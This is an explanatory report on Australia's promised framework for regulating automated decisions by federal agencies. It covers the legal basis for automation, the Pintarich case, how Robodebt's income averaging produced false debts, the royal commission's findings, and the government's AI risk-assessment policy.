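# Australia's planned framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

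## What the government announced in July 2026

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer program, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to make all or part of an administrative decision. Australia's federal (Commonwealth) departments and other agencies have used it for decades. Since 2001, a section of social security law has let the head of the responsible department arrange for programs to make decisions. Laws on migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements now contain similar provisions. Most of the programs are fairly simple, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department. A typical one calculates a rate of payment from a formula in an Act.

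On 20 July 2026 the government announced that it would develop a framework to better regulate automated decisions by federal agencies. Three years earlier, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, had reported on Robodebt. That unlawful federal scheme used averaged income to raise welfare debts from the mid-2010s until 2019. As of early December 2026, the framework does not exist and no draft appears to be public. Anyone designing or judging checks on automated decisions therefore has to rely on older law and guidance, and on the proposals that preceded the announcement.

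### One item in a list of five

Six ministers and assistant ministers promised the framework in a single bullet point of a joint media release, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They said it would "better regulate" how federal agencies use automated decision-making, and put the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, in charge of developing it. The bullet point cites "the importance of ensuring fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", including decisions involving new technologies such as AI. The release gives no further detail about the framework. Its other four priorities are a legislated duty of care for AI companies, a second round of privacy reform, AI safety at work, and an examination of whether consumer law is adequate for risks such as surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents.

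The release sets no specific rules for agencies. It gives no deadline or budget, and it leaves open whether there will be a statute. A "framework" could be an Act of Parliament or a policy document that ministers can rewrite on their own. The stated aims, "fair, accurate and transparent", cannot be checked until someone decides how many errors are too many, which groups of people to compare, and who is entitled to see what.

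Some press coverage went further. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, ran under a headline that said AI in state decisions would be checked for accuracy and fairness. The article itself is more careful, describing a political decision rather than a finished law. It lists what the government had yet to settle: which systems the rules would cover, whether they would bind contractors, what explanations citizens would get, how appeals would work and which body would provide oversight.

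The headline is wrong because ministers ordered no checks in July, and the framework they promised does not concern AI alone. The mistake is easy to make because the bullet about the framework is in a list of AI safety priorities under a title about AI. The bullet covers automated decision-making, including but not limited to decisions that use AI, and the government had already described the planned framework as "technology-neutral" in April 2026. An agency that took the framework to be about AI would leave out the simple programs that make most automated federal decisions. Robodebt went wrong without AI.

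### What an administrative decision is

An administrative decision is, roughly, one in which a government body applies a law to a particular person or business and settles the matter. Granting a licence and refusing a claim for a payment are examples, and failing to issue a certificate can also be one. The Attorney-General's Department describes a "primary decision" as an original decision affecting an individual that is administrative in character and "final or operative and determinative", a phrase from the 1990 High Court case *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*.

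The *Bond* test excludes much of the work that leads to a decision. Suppose an official refuses a claim because they find that the claimant earned $900 in a fortnight. The refusal is a decision, but the finding usually is not, unless the Act provides for it separately and it resolves an issue of substance. This is awkward for automation because agencies often use programs for these intermediate steps.

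Federal law also has a broader concept, administrative action, which includes exercising a power or performing a duty, such as holding a hearing, investigating a matter or monitoring someone's conduct. Existing Acts are inconsistent about whether permission to automate extends to administrative action. In 2024 the department asked the public whether the framework should cover all administrative action or only decisions. Covering all administrative action would include most of what government does to people, but it would also burden agencies with requirements for steps that affect nobody's rights. A framework limited to decisions would be less burdensome, but it would miss automated steps that settle the outcome before any legal decision is made. The July 2026 announcement refers only to "decision-making" and does not resolve the question.

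At the other end is ordinary office automation, such as a program that sorts letters to a minister and sends each to the right desk. It needs no authority from Parliament, and the department regards it as lower risk.

### Programs that follow rules and programs that infer them

A rules-based system applies fixed "if this, then that" instructions written by people. The department's example is a payment that an agency must approve if the applicant is over 18. The program works out the applicant's age from the date of birth on their identity documents and approves the payment if they are old enough. The instructions that turn the law into such steps are called business rules. Because these rules are written down, a reviewer can compare them with the Act. They may well not match, because a programmer can mistype a figure or simplify the law in a way that changes its meaning. The program will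 then repeat the mistake in every case it handles.

A machine-learning system infers its own decision pattern from past data. The department's example is a payment that is due if the applicant's purpose is charitable. The system infers whether a new application qualifies from earlier applications and officials' decisions on them, without a programmed definition of "charitable". It can handle messier facts than a list of rules could, but it can also reproduce any bias those officials had, and even its programmers may be unable to explain why an application failed. A checker cannot read the pattern directly and has to test the system on cases to find out how it behaves.

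The program that calculates a family's fortnightly welfare payment, for example, is rules-based because it applies a formula to the family's circumstances. SmartGate, the automated passport gate at Australian airports, is an AI system that most travellers have encountered. The Department of Home Affairs names it as the only AI that the public deals with directly, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, a page on a third-party site that follows agencies' statements about AI. In the same statement, Home Affairs commits to having a person review any administrative decision or action that involves AI and affects an individual.

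AI and automated decision-making overlap but are not the same. A payment calculator, for example, automates decisions without using AI. Officials can also use AI for tasks that involve no administrative decision, such as tidying up meeting notes with a chatbot. The department said in 2024 that its reform project would not cover government use of AI in general.

### From fetching a file to deciding alone

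How much a program does matters as much as how it works. The Attorney-General's Department set out a range of arrangements that still involve a person, short of a program making the full decision. The right-hand column below illustrates each case with the same hypothetical claim for an income-tested payment.

| What the program does | What the official does | In the imagined claim |
|---|---|---|
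| Fetches data without analysing it | Reads the data and decides | The claimant's payslips appear on the official's screen |
| Analyses the data and raises prompts | Analyses the information and decides | The program flags a payslip that does not fit the declared income |
| Recommends a decision | Signs, with little or no analysis | The screen shows "refuse" and the official accepts |
| Prepares a proposed decision | Checks the program's work, then signs | The official redoes the income sum before accepting |
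| Fills in a letter from data the official typed in | Reviews the letter and signs | The official reads the draft refusal and sends it |
| Makes the full decision | Nothing, in the individual case | The program refuses the claim and sends the letter |

When software recommends a refusal, one official may accept it at a glance while another using the same software redoes the calculation. A design document will describe both as human decisions. To tell them apart, a checker has to look at what staff do with the recommendations and how often they reject one.

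The law doesn't help much here either, because if a decision is the final and determinative step, the official who signs it has made it, however little thought they gave it. The department recognised this problem and suggested that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as a program that decides alone. Nobody outside government yet knows whether the framework will adopt that idea, which is one of the more important open questions about it.

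A person can also be involved only before the automated step. In aged care, human assessors collect information about an older person, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool then classifies that person for funding. Assessors could not override the result, according to *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, iTnews' report on the July 2026 announcement.

Programs that make decisions without a human tend to handle routine, high-volume work. The department says a program can automatically approve low-risk applications for drone noise certificates, and it lists business name registration among the decisions that agencies have automated or could automate. It argues that a well-designed program can be quicker and more consistent than staff who have to keep up with complicated and often amended legislation, and this is surely right for work of this kind.

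### How the promise came about

The Attorney-General's Department found 46 Acts with provisions that authorise automated decision-making. Parliament had added these provisions one at a time over more than two decades. Some only grant the power to automate, while others attach safeguards. The Robodebt royal commission strongly criticised this piecemeal approach, and two of the 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report deal with it.

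Recommendation 17.1 begins: "The Commonwealth should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. It then attaches three conditions wherever agencies automate decisions:

- Anyone affected by a decision should have "a clear path" to a review of it.
- Departmental websites should tell people that automated decision-making is in use and explain "in plain language how the process works".
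- Agencies should release their business rules and algorithms, so as to allow "independent expert scrutiny".

Under Recommendation 17.2, the Commonwealth should "consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing body", that can monitor and audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover the technical side of the processes and their effects on "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability".

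Both recommendations ask the government only to "consider" acting, so it could accept them in full, consider them and then do nothing without breaking its word. In 2023 the government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework, as Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It linked the audit body to the same work, since the department expected the new framework to inform what the government did about recommendation 17.2. The July 2026 announcement does not mention an audit body.

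Public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. In its consultation paper, the department asked about safeguards at three points: before an agency starts using a system, while the system is running, and in each individual decision. The reasoning came from Robodebt. Complaints, merits review (a fresh look by someone who can replace the decision) and judicial review (a court's examination of whether it was lawful) all depend on an affected person taking action, and an unlawful scheme can do a great deal of harm before any of them stops it. Mandatory checks by the agency happen even if nobody complains.

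The Attorney-General's Department received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and held 8 roundtables and 3 bilateral discussions, according to *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, its summary of the process. Participants included lawyers, computer scientists, businesses, state and territory agencies, and groups representing vulnerable people. Although the department had the survey translated into seven languages, only 20 people responded, so each accounts for five percentage points in the published charts. Thirteen already knew that agencies used automated systems, and none wanted laxer rules for programs than for human officials. Such a small sample is not much evidence about Australians at large.

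The recurring themes in the submissions and meetings, which carry more weight, were transparency, fairness and accountability, and consistency across government. Participants also wanted agencies to assess risks before using a system, and exemptions from safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security or law enforcement. The Attorney-General’s Department published its findings in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the text version of which is dated August 2025. The department made no proposal of its own, and the only next step in the summary is that it is considering the feedback.

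The fullest official account of the plan is in the Australian Government's (2026) response to a Senate committee on the adoption of AI. The committee reported in November 2024, and the government tabled its response on 1 April 2026. In the part on automated decision-making, the government states that it accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, and that the Attorney-General's Department is developing "a consistent legislative framework" for the delivery of government services. The framework is meant to provide "an enabling environment" for safe and responsible automation and to make safeguards and transparency requirements consistent.

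The April response called the framework "legislative", but the July media release left that word out. The omission is weak evidence of a retreat, since the word may have been cut to keep a bullet point short. Ministers may also have wanted to leave open whether to legislate. The April response is the better text to cite for anyone who wants to hold the government to passing a law.

### The position in early December 2026

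The government seems to have released no draft, consultation paper or ministerial statement on the framework since the July 2026 announcement. Officials may have said more at Senate estimates hearings, where senators question departments about their work, so the lack of a public draft does not necessarily mean there has been no progress.

Two later developments are easy to confuse with the framework. On 31 August the Attorney-General released draft privacy legislation for comment. Her media release, the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), covers matters such as consent and the erasure of personal data, but does not mention the framework. On 7 September a bill that would regulate automated decisions by agencies reached Parliament. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) is a private member's bill, not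 a government bill.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory safeguards and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced AI models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Those companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. This announcement is the most likely source of confusion because it sounds like what the July release lacked, but its standards would not cover an agency that miscalculates a pension with a rules-based system.

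Albanese has also promised national AI laws for early 2027. National Cabinet, made up of the leaders of the federal, state and territory governments, mentioned data centres and training when describing those laws, but not decisions by agencies. A joint parliamentary committee on AI has since delivered its final report. It made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

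In the meantime the 46 Acts stay in force, and so does general administrative law, which applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Parliament still grants new automation powers one bill at a time. Since at least March 2026, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) has required departments that want such a power to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they instruct the government's legislative drafters.

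The next fixed date is 10 December 2026, when a separate reform takes effect. The Privacy Act will then require the bodies it regulates, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and which kinds of personal information they use to do so. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, published guidance on this requirement on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

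## Checking that the law allows the automation

An agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and a power to decide something is not automatically a power to let a computer decide it. That makes the first check on an automated system a legal one, which comes before anyone measures accuracy or fairness. Officials considering automation should first ask whether they have "the legal power to make decisions in this way at all", as the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, told British government lawyers. In Australian terms the check has four steps:

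1. Find the power. Which section of which Act is the agency using, and who holds the power under it?
2. Find the provision that lets a computer exercise that power, and read its limits.
3. Identify any discretion, meaning a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the facts of a case.
4. Compare the business rules with the statute, line by line.

### The power and the permission

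One power that has caused trouble in court is the Commissioner of Taxation's power to cancel, or "remit", interest on unpaid tax under section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953. The Commissioner cannot handle every request personally, and so delegates the power to deputy commissioners, who authorise officers to act in their name. A checker can ask to see the document for each delegation and authorisation.

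Sales warns against assuming that a power to delegate to officials also covers "delegation" to an automated system, since legislators will often not have had computers in mind. He was describing English law, but the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the Australian government's bills, takes a similar position. According to its March 2026 guidance, a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The guidance is advice to departments on preparing bills, and it carries a warning that it is neither official policy nor a substitute for legal advice.

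The proposed definition of automated decision-making includes programs that recommend a decision or match data for an official, but the requirement for express authority does not cover them. An agency that lacks this authority therefore has a reason to describe its system as only recommending decisions, even if officials accept every recommendation without reading it.

The Attorney-General's Department found 46 Acts with provisions authorising automation, and these provisions vary in scope and wording. Some cover only specified decisions. Others cover any decision under the Act and anything related to making it, and a further group extends to other administrative action. Many refer to a "computer program", but the Australian Passports Act 2005 refers to "methods (including technologies)", and one provision of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 refers to processes "to assist decision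 making". A provision about assistance may not be a safe legal basis for a program that decides alone, but the business names Act has a separate section for decisions by computer.

Safeguards vary as well. As an example of fuller safeguards, the department cites a 2024 Act that creates a register of the names businesses use to send text messages. When the communications regulator automates decisions under the Act, the regulator's chair must announce this on its website and list the provisions involved.

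The department counted 46 Acts by reading the legislation, so the figure does not show how many automated systems are in use or whether a provision authorises each one. Checking that requires starting with each system, finding the section that authorises it, and recording the section's scope and any conditions. For example, a provision limited to "decisions" may not cover a program that conducts part of an investigation.

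### Who has made an automated decision

The drafting guidance requires a provision authorising automation to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the automated decisions. Such provisions usually treat the computer program's decision as that person's own. The nominee is typically the minister, the head of the department or the agency's chief executive. The guidance also allows the nominee to be the agency itself where it is a separate legal entity, which seems inconsistent with the requirement for a natural person.

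Treating the program's decision as the department head's own is a legal fiction, since the head will never see most of the cases. It is useful because a person who wants to challenge the decision knows whose decision to challenge. If the program misapplies the Act, the mistake still counts, because the law treats the department head as having made it.

### Whether the output is a decision at all

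Without such a provision, the legal status of the computer's output is unclear. The leading case on this question is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, roughly A$821,000 of it in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to remit all the interest. An officer in Hobart discussed the request with both men, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept a payment of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge, by 30 January 2015.

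The officer had not read the letter before it went out, and later said that the sentence about interest should not have been there. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* says the template did not let him customise the text or the interest calculation. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office decided to remit only a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again.

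Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They adopted an earlier refugee case's description of a decision as involving a conclusion reached through a mental process and then expressed in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer wrongly thought he lacked the authority to remit so much interest and had reached no conclusion on the request. Nobody else had considered it. The majority therefore found that there had been no decision to remit, even though they agreed with Pintarich about the natural reading of the letter. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

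Justice Kerr dissented. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend on automated systems, and he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates and then signs without checking, missing the typist's mistake. He added that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. Without such a test, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking.

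The High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal on 17 October 2018 because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). The majority's approach therefore stands, but it is unclear how widely it applies. The judges called the two elements a general statement that may not apply to every issue, whereas AUSPUBLAW's commentary on the case, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), presents them as requirements for any valid decision.

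Kerr's concern is hard to dismiss. When a program decides alone, no official reaches a conclusion, so a strict requirement for a mental process would mean that the program never makes a decision. The tax office benefited from that reasoning in *Pintarich*. On other facts, the same reasoning could leave a person with no decision to appeal against, or leave an agency unable to enforce what its computer had sent out. A provision that treats the program's output as the department head's decision ought to remove most of the difficulty, because a decision then exists by law even though no official reached one. Agencies therefore have a practical reason to find the provision before building the system, and to have officers read what the system sends in their name.

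### Why discretion is hard to automate

The power in *Pintarich* is also a good example of discretion. The Commissioner may remit interest on grounds that include "special circumstances" making it "fair and reasonable" to do so, or where remission is "otherwise appropriate".

Suppose a programmer turned this into a business rule that the office will remit interest if the taxpayer spent at least 14 days in hospital. The rule is clear and would treat like cases alike, but it would refuse a taxpayer whose records burned in a bushfire, even though an official applying the Act could have remitted the interest. Adding fires to the list would still leave out other misfortunes. The section requires a judgement about one person's circumstances, and the program replaces that judgement with a fixed question.

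Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it can make a decision unlawful. The drafting guidance's other examples of decisions that call for judgement include whether someone is a "fit and proper person", whether they have made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. Senate committees that examine bills look for provisions that allow such decisions to be automated. They also ask whether a system might apply predetermined criteria inflexibly and whether the sponsoring agency has consulted the Attorney-General's Department.

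Machine learning helps only somewhat, because a person may still have a relevant circumstance that the training data did not include, as Sales points out.

An authority may still adopt a general rule if it remains willing to listen to a person who says the rule should not apply. Sales notes that courts also increasingly value consistency, which a program is good at. He suggests that a program could help with discretionary decisions by raising "red flags" for an official to examine. The official would need the authority and competence to change the result, and would have to consider all the relevant data.

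The Attorney-General's Department also describes automating only the factual or objective elements of a discretionary decision. In the tax example, a program could calculate how late the payment was and how much interest had built up, and an official would then decide what was fair.

### Comparing the business rules with the Act

Even where a statute leaves no room for judgement, the program may not apply it correctly. In the earlier example, an agency must approve a payment for anyone over 18. A program that stores age in whole years and tests whether the number is greater than 18 will refuse everyone until they turn 19. Because the code closely resembles the wording of the law, a programmer could read it several times without noticing the error. A lawyer who doesn't know how the system stores ages could miss it too, so the programmer and the lawyer need to check the code against the statute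 together.

For each business rule, agencies should identify the words of the Act that it applies and check that the units, time periods and exceptions match. They also need to check the evidence that the system relies on. One safeguard proposed in the department's 2024 consultation paper would require whoever controls a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on "grounds or information on which an officer could have made that decision". The proposal has no legal force, but it is a good test, because a computer cannot lawfully reach a result that an official with the same information could not lawfully have reached.

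Robodebt failed that test. It might well have passed a narrower one, because social security law had permitted decisions by computer since 2001 and an income test is a formula that involves little obvious discretion.

### How Robodebt worked

The Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments under the Centrelink name, developed the scheme. The Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that April. The scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

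Welfare recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, and their payments depended on those amounts. The tax office held annual figures. Where the welfare department lacked fortnightly figures, the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. It then recalculated their benefits and claimed back the difference. Recipients had to disprove the debt, which could mean finding evidence of their earnings in particular fortnights years before.

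During Robodebt's "Online Compliance Intervention" phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts, according to the royal commission (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The commission described the automation as a system of business rules that could not depart from its defined actions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). That phase accounted for 220,439 reviews before 2017. The two later phases added 681,292 and 247,459, according to the Australian Government's response to the commission, so most reviews took place after the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism.

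Estimates of the harm from Robodebt differ mainly in the number of people affected. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites the commission's report for 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to repay or write off. An earlier Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, put the figures at A$1.73 billion and about 433,000 people, and said some 381,000 of them had faced demands for almost A$752 million, often from private debt collectors. A headcount should therefore be cited with its source.

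### Correct arithmetic, wrong premise

A simplified example shows how a false debt arose. Suppose a benefit recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight, the "free area", without losing any benefit. Above that, the payment falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar, which is the "taper". For earnings above the free area, the reduction in each fortnight's benefit is therefore:

reduction = 0.5 × (earnings − A$150)

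Ana earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. She is entitled to the full benefit for those fortnights, and she receives it.

Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. A program that applies this average to each fortnight she was on benefits calculates that her payment should have been lower by 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to an overpayment of A$2,275, although she actually owes nothing.

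In another example, Ben earns A$500 every fortnight of the year. He receives benefits for the same 13 fortnights and falsely reports no income.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight off benefits | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Annual income | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$2,275 |
| Overpayment found by averaging | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |

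Averaging gives the right answer for Ben and the wrong one for Ana, and nobody could tell from their annual incomes alone which of them had been honest. A tester comparing the program with its specification would have found no fault, because the program divided by 26, subtracted the free area and applied the taper as designed. The error was the legal premise that an annual total can establish what a person earned in a particular fortnight. At most, the mismatch was a reason to look for payslips or bank records.

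People like Ana were common. The method assumed stable earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the royal commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that this assumption was unlikely to hold for the many people without standard full-time hours. He singled out students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. According to Carney, data the departments already held at the time contradicted the assumption of stable incomes.

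### The warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed process was unlawful, according to InDaily Queensland's *A question of ethics* (2023).

In January 2017 Mark Gladman, a lawyer at the Department of Human Services, told a colleague that the arguments for income averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice promptly from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal practice, as InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported from the commission's hearings.

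Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* describes two delays in sharing legal advice between departments. In August 2018 the Department of Social Services had advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, but did not urgently pass it on to the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. The commission found that if it had, the Department of Human Services should have gone sooner to the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer. The Department of Human Services did not brief the Solicitor-General until August 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that there was no proper legal basis for raising debts solely on averaged income. The Department of Human Services then waited six weeks before telling the Department of Social Services.

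The 2018 advice was only a draft, and a draft is easy to treat as unfinished. A checker who asks whether an agency "has legal advice" may therefore learn very little from a truthful yes. It is better to ask for the final version, whether it covers the exact calculation in the program, and who has read it.

### What the courts decided

Deanna Amato's case ended the use of income averaging as the sole basis for a debt. Centrelink had spread her income for the 2012 financial year across 26 fortnights, added a 10 per cent penalty and taken her tax refund. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to, her lawyers announced in Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). According to the orders, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, there was "no probative material" to support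 the assumption that she had earned her income evenly. The government conceded that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were also unlawful.

In its orders, the court called the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reported. Here the phrase means only that the decision-maker had no evidence capable of supporting the conclusion, a fault that better code could not have fixed.

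The government conceded, so no judge had to rule on a contested defence of averaging. As a result of the concession, the government announced that month that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

In a class action, the Commonwealth conceded, and the court found, that it had no proper legal basis for raising, demanding or recovering debts based on averaged tax office data, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Justice Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement in June 2021, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The settlement was in addition to the government's promise to refund about A$751 million.

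Evidence from the royal commission later reopened the case. By Carney's account, a second settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million and took the total to A$2.4 billion. The Federal Court of Australia dealt with the settlement's approval in June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

### What the royal commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act 1991's rules for calculating income. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). She also found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" (quoted in Self-Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal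 Commission Report Excerpts*).

Some of the failure was deliberate. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people referred by the royal commission. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. In 2015 Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. In 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A legal check that relies on an agency's summary of its own system is open to the same kind of deception, which is a good reason to compare the Act with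 the system's working rules.

The royal commission also made several recommendations about how legal advice reaches decision-makers. It said every new budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, which is separate from whether Parliament has authorised the spending. When departments circulate a proposal to ministers and other agencies, they should attach any legal advice on that point and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with it. The commission also said the two welfare departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. According to the anti-corruption commission, the changes to the budget process are now in place.

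## Grading the risk before a system is used

A lawful program can still do a great deal of damage, and no agency has the staff to check every program with equal care. Someone has to decide, before a system goes live, how much testing, review and human oversight it needs. Five questions settle most of that:

- What could the person lose: a few dollars, or the help that gets them out of bed in the morning?
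- How many people will the system deal with?
- Can the agency undo the harm if the system gets a case wrong?
- How much judgement does the decision call for?
- Does anyone stand between the program's output and what happens to the person?

The number of people affected matters because a program repeats its mistake in every case, so small errors add up. If a program underpaid ten million claims by A$2 each, hardly anyone would lose enough to complain, but claimants would lose A$20 million in total.

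Whether an agency can undo the harm is separate from how large the loss is. The government could refund Robodebt payments, but it could not give people back the months they spent fighting false debts. Human review lowers the risk very little if the official approves the system's output without checking it.

Australia and Canada both ask officials versions of these questions, but Australian assessors take the worst single rating as the overall rating, while Canadian assessors add up points.

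### What the federal AI policy requires

Federal agencies already have to grade some of their systems under the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government. According to the policy's *Implementation* section (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), the current version took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds departments and other agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which have a separate legal identity, are encouraged but not required to apply it. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

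The policy covers any use of AI that will materially influence administrative decisions, involves personal data, could do more than insignificant harm, or might significantly affect the public without human review. For each such use, an agency must start an impact assessment at the design stage. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires the agency to finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment.

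The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes how the grading works. An assessing officer rates eight risks:

- barriers to using government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- loss of privacy
- security risks from the data
- security risks from the AI system itself
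- damage to public confidence in the government

For each risk, the officer estimates a likelihood and a consequence, then uses a matrix to combine them into a rating. This rating is for the "inherent" risk, the risk before the agency adds any new safeguards. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, and officers who are unsure or disagree should choose the higher rating.

If every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend ending the assessment there, but an approving officer must agree. If any risk is medium or high, the agency must complete the full assessment, reduce the system's scope until every risk is low, or abandon the system.

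If a system is rated high-risk, a board or senior executive must govern it and receive a review of it at least every 12 months. The agency must also report the system to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), but it doesn't need the DTA's permission to adopt it. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* says the report "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

A weakness of the guidance is that it mixes how badly people are harmed with how many are harmed. It describes "severe" harm as profound and affecting broad segments of the public, and "minor" harm as isolated incidents with mild effects. If a faulty tool left a dozen people without essential care, the harm would be profound but isolated, so two careful officers could rate it quite differently.

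### Names, registers and dates

Each agency must have an accountable official who is responsible for carrying out the policy, and each AI use within the policy's scope must have an accountable owner. The owner is responsible for the impact assessment, monitoring the system, and updating the assessment when the system changes materially. Agencies may split either role between several people, and owners may delegate the work. That is sensible for a large system, but a checker should ask who is responsible for each part.

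Agencies must also keep an internal register of these uses. It records each use's owner, its ratings before and after safeguards, and the date of its latest assessment. Agencies share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The policy doesn't require them to publish it, though they must publish a general statement about their use of AI.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies 12 months from the policy's start, until 15 December 2026, to name the owners and create the register. Agencies must begin assessing new uses by the same date, and they have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed. An agency may therefore have been able to launch an AI system in mid-2026 without assessing it and grade its risk only months later.

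In January 2026 the Department of Social Services, one of the two departments behind Robodebt, described its process for assessing AI uses as "in development", with a target date of 1 December 2026. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, keeps a copy of that statement. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), Kate Chaney, the MP who later introduced the private member's bill on automated decisions, cites research from an Australian centre on automated decision-making which suggests that not all agencies comply with the policy. Neither source shows how good the completed assessments are.

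### The systems the policy misses

The policy uses the OECD's definition of AI, given in full in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". On an ordinary reading, this excludes rules-based systems, because they infer nothing. The register supports this reading, since its field for the type of technology lists generative AI, machine learning, language processing and computer vision, but not fixed rules.

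Most federal automation therefore falls outside the policy, and Robodebt would have too. Under the assessment guidance, agencies should consider non-AI alternatives, because these may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. This is good advice, but an agency that chooses such an alternative no longer has to grade the system under the policy.

Agencies that use rules-based systems still have some duties. The heads of federal agencies must maintain a system for managing risk, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide recommends a risk assessment before an agency automates decisions. But the guide is voluntary, and the general duty does not specify what to ask about a program that decides claims. In its 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department raised the option of requiring a risk assessment for automated decision-making generally, perhaps by adapting existing processes to avoid duplication.

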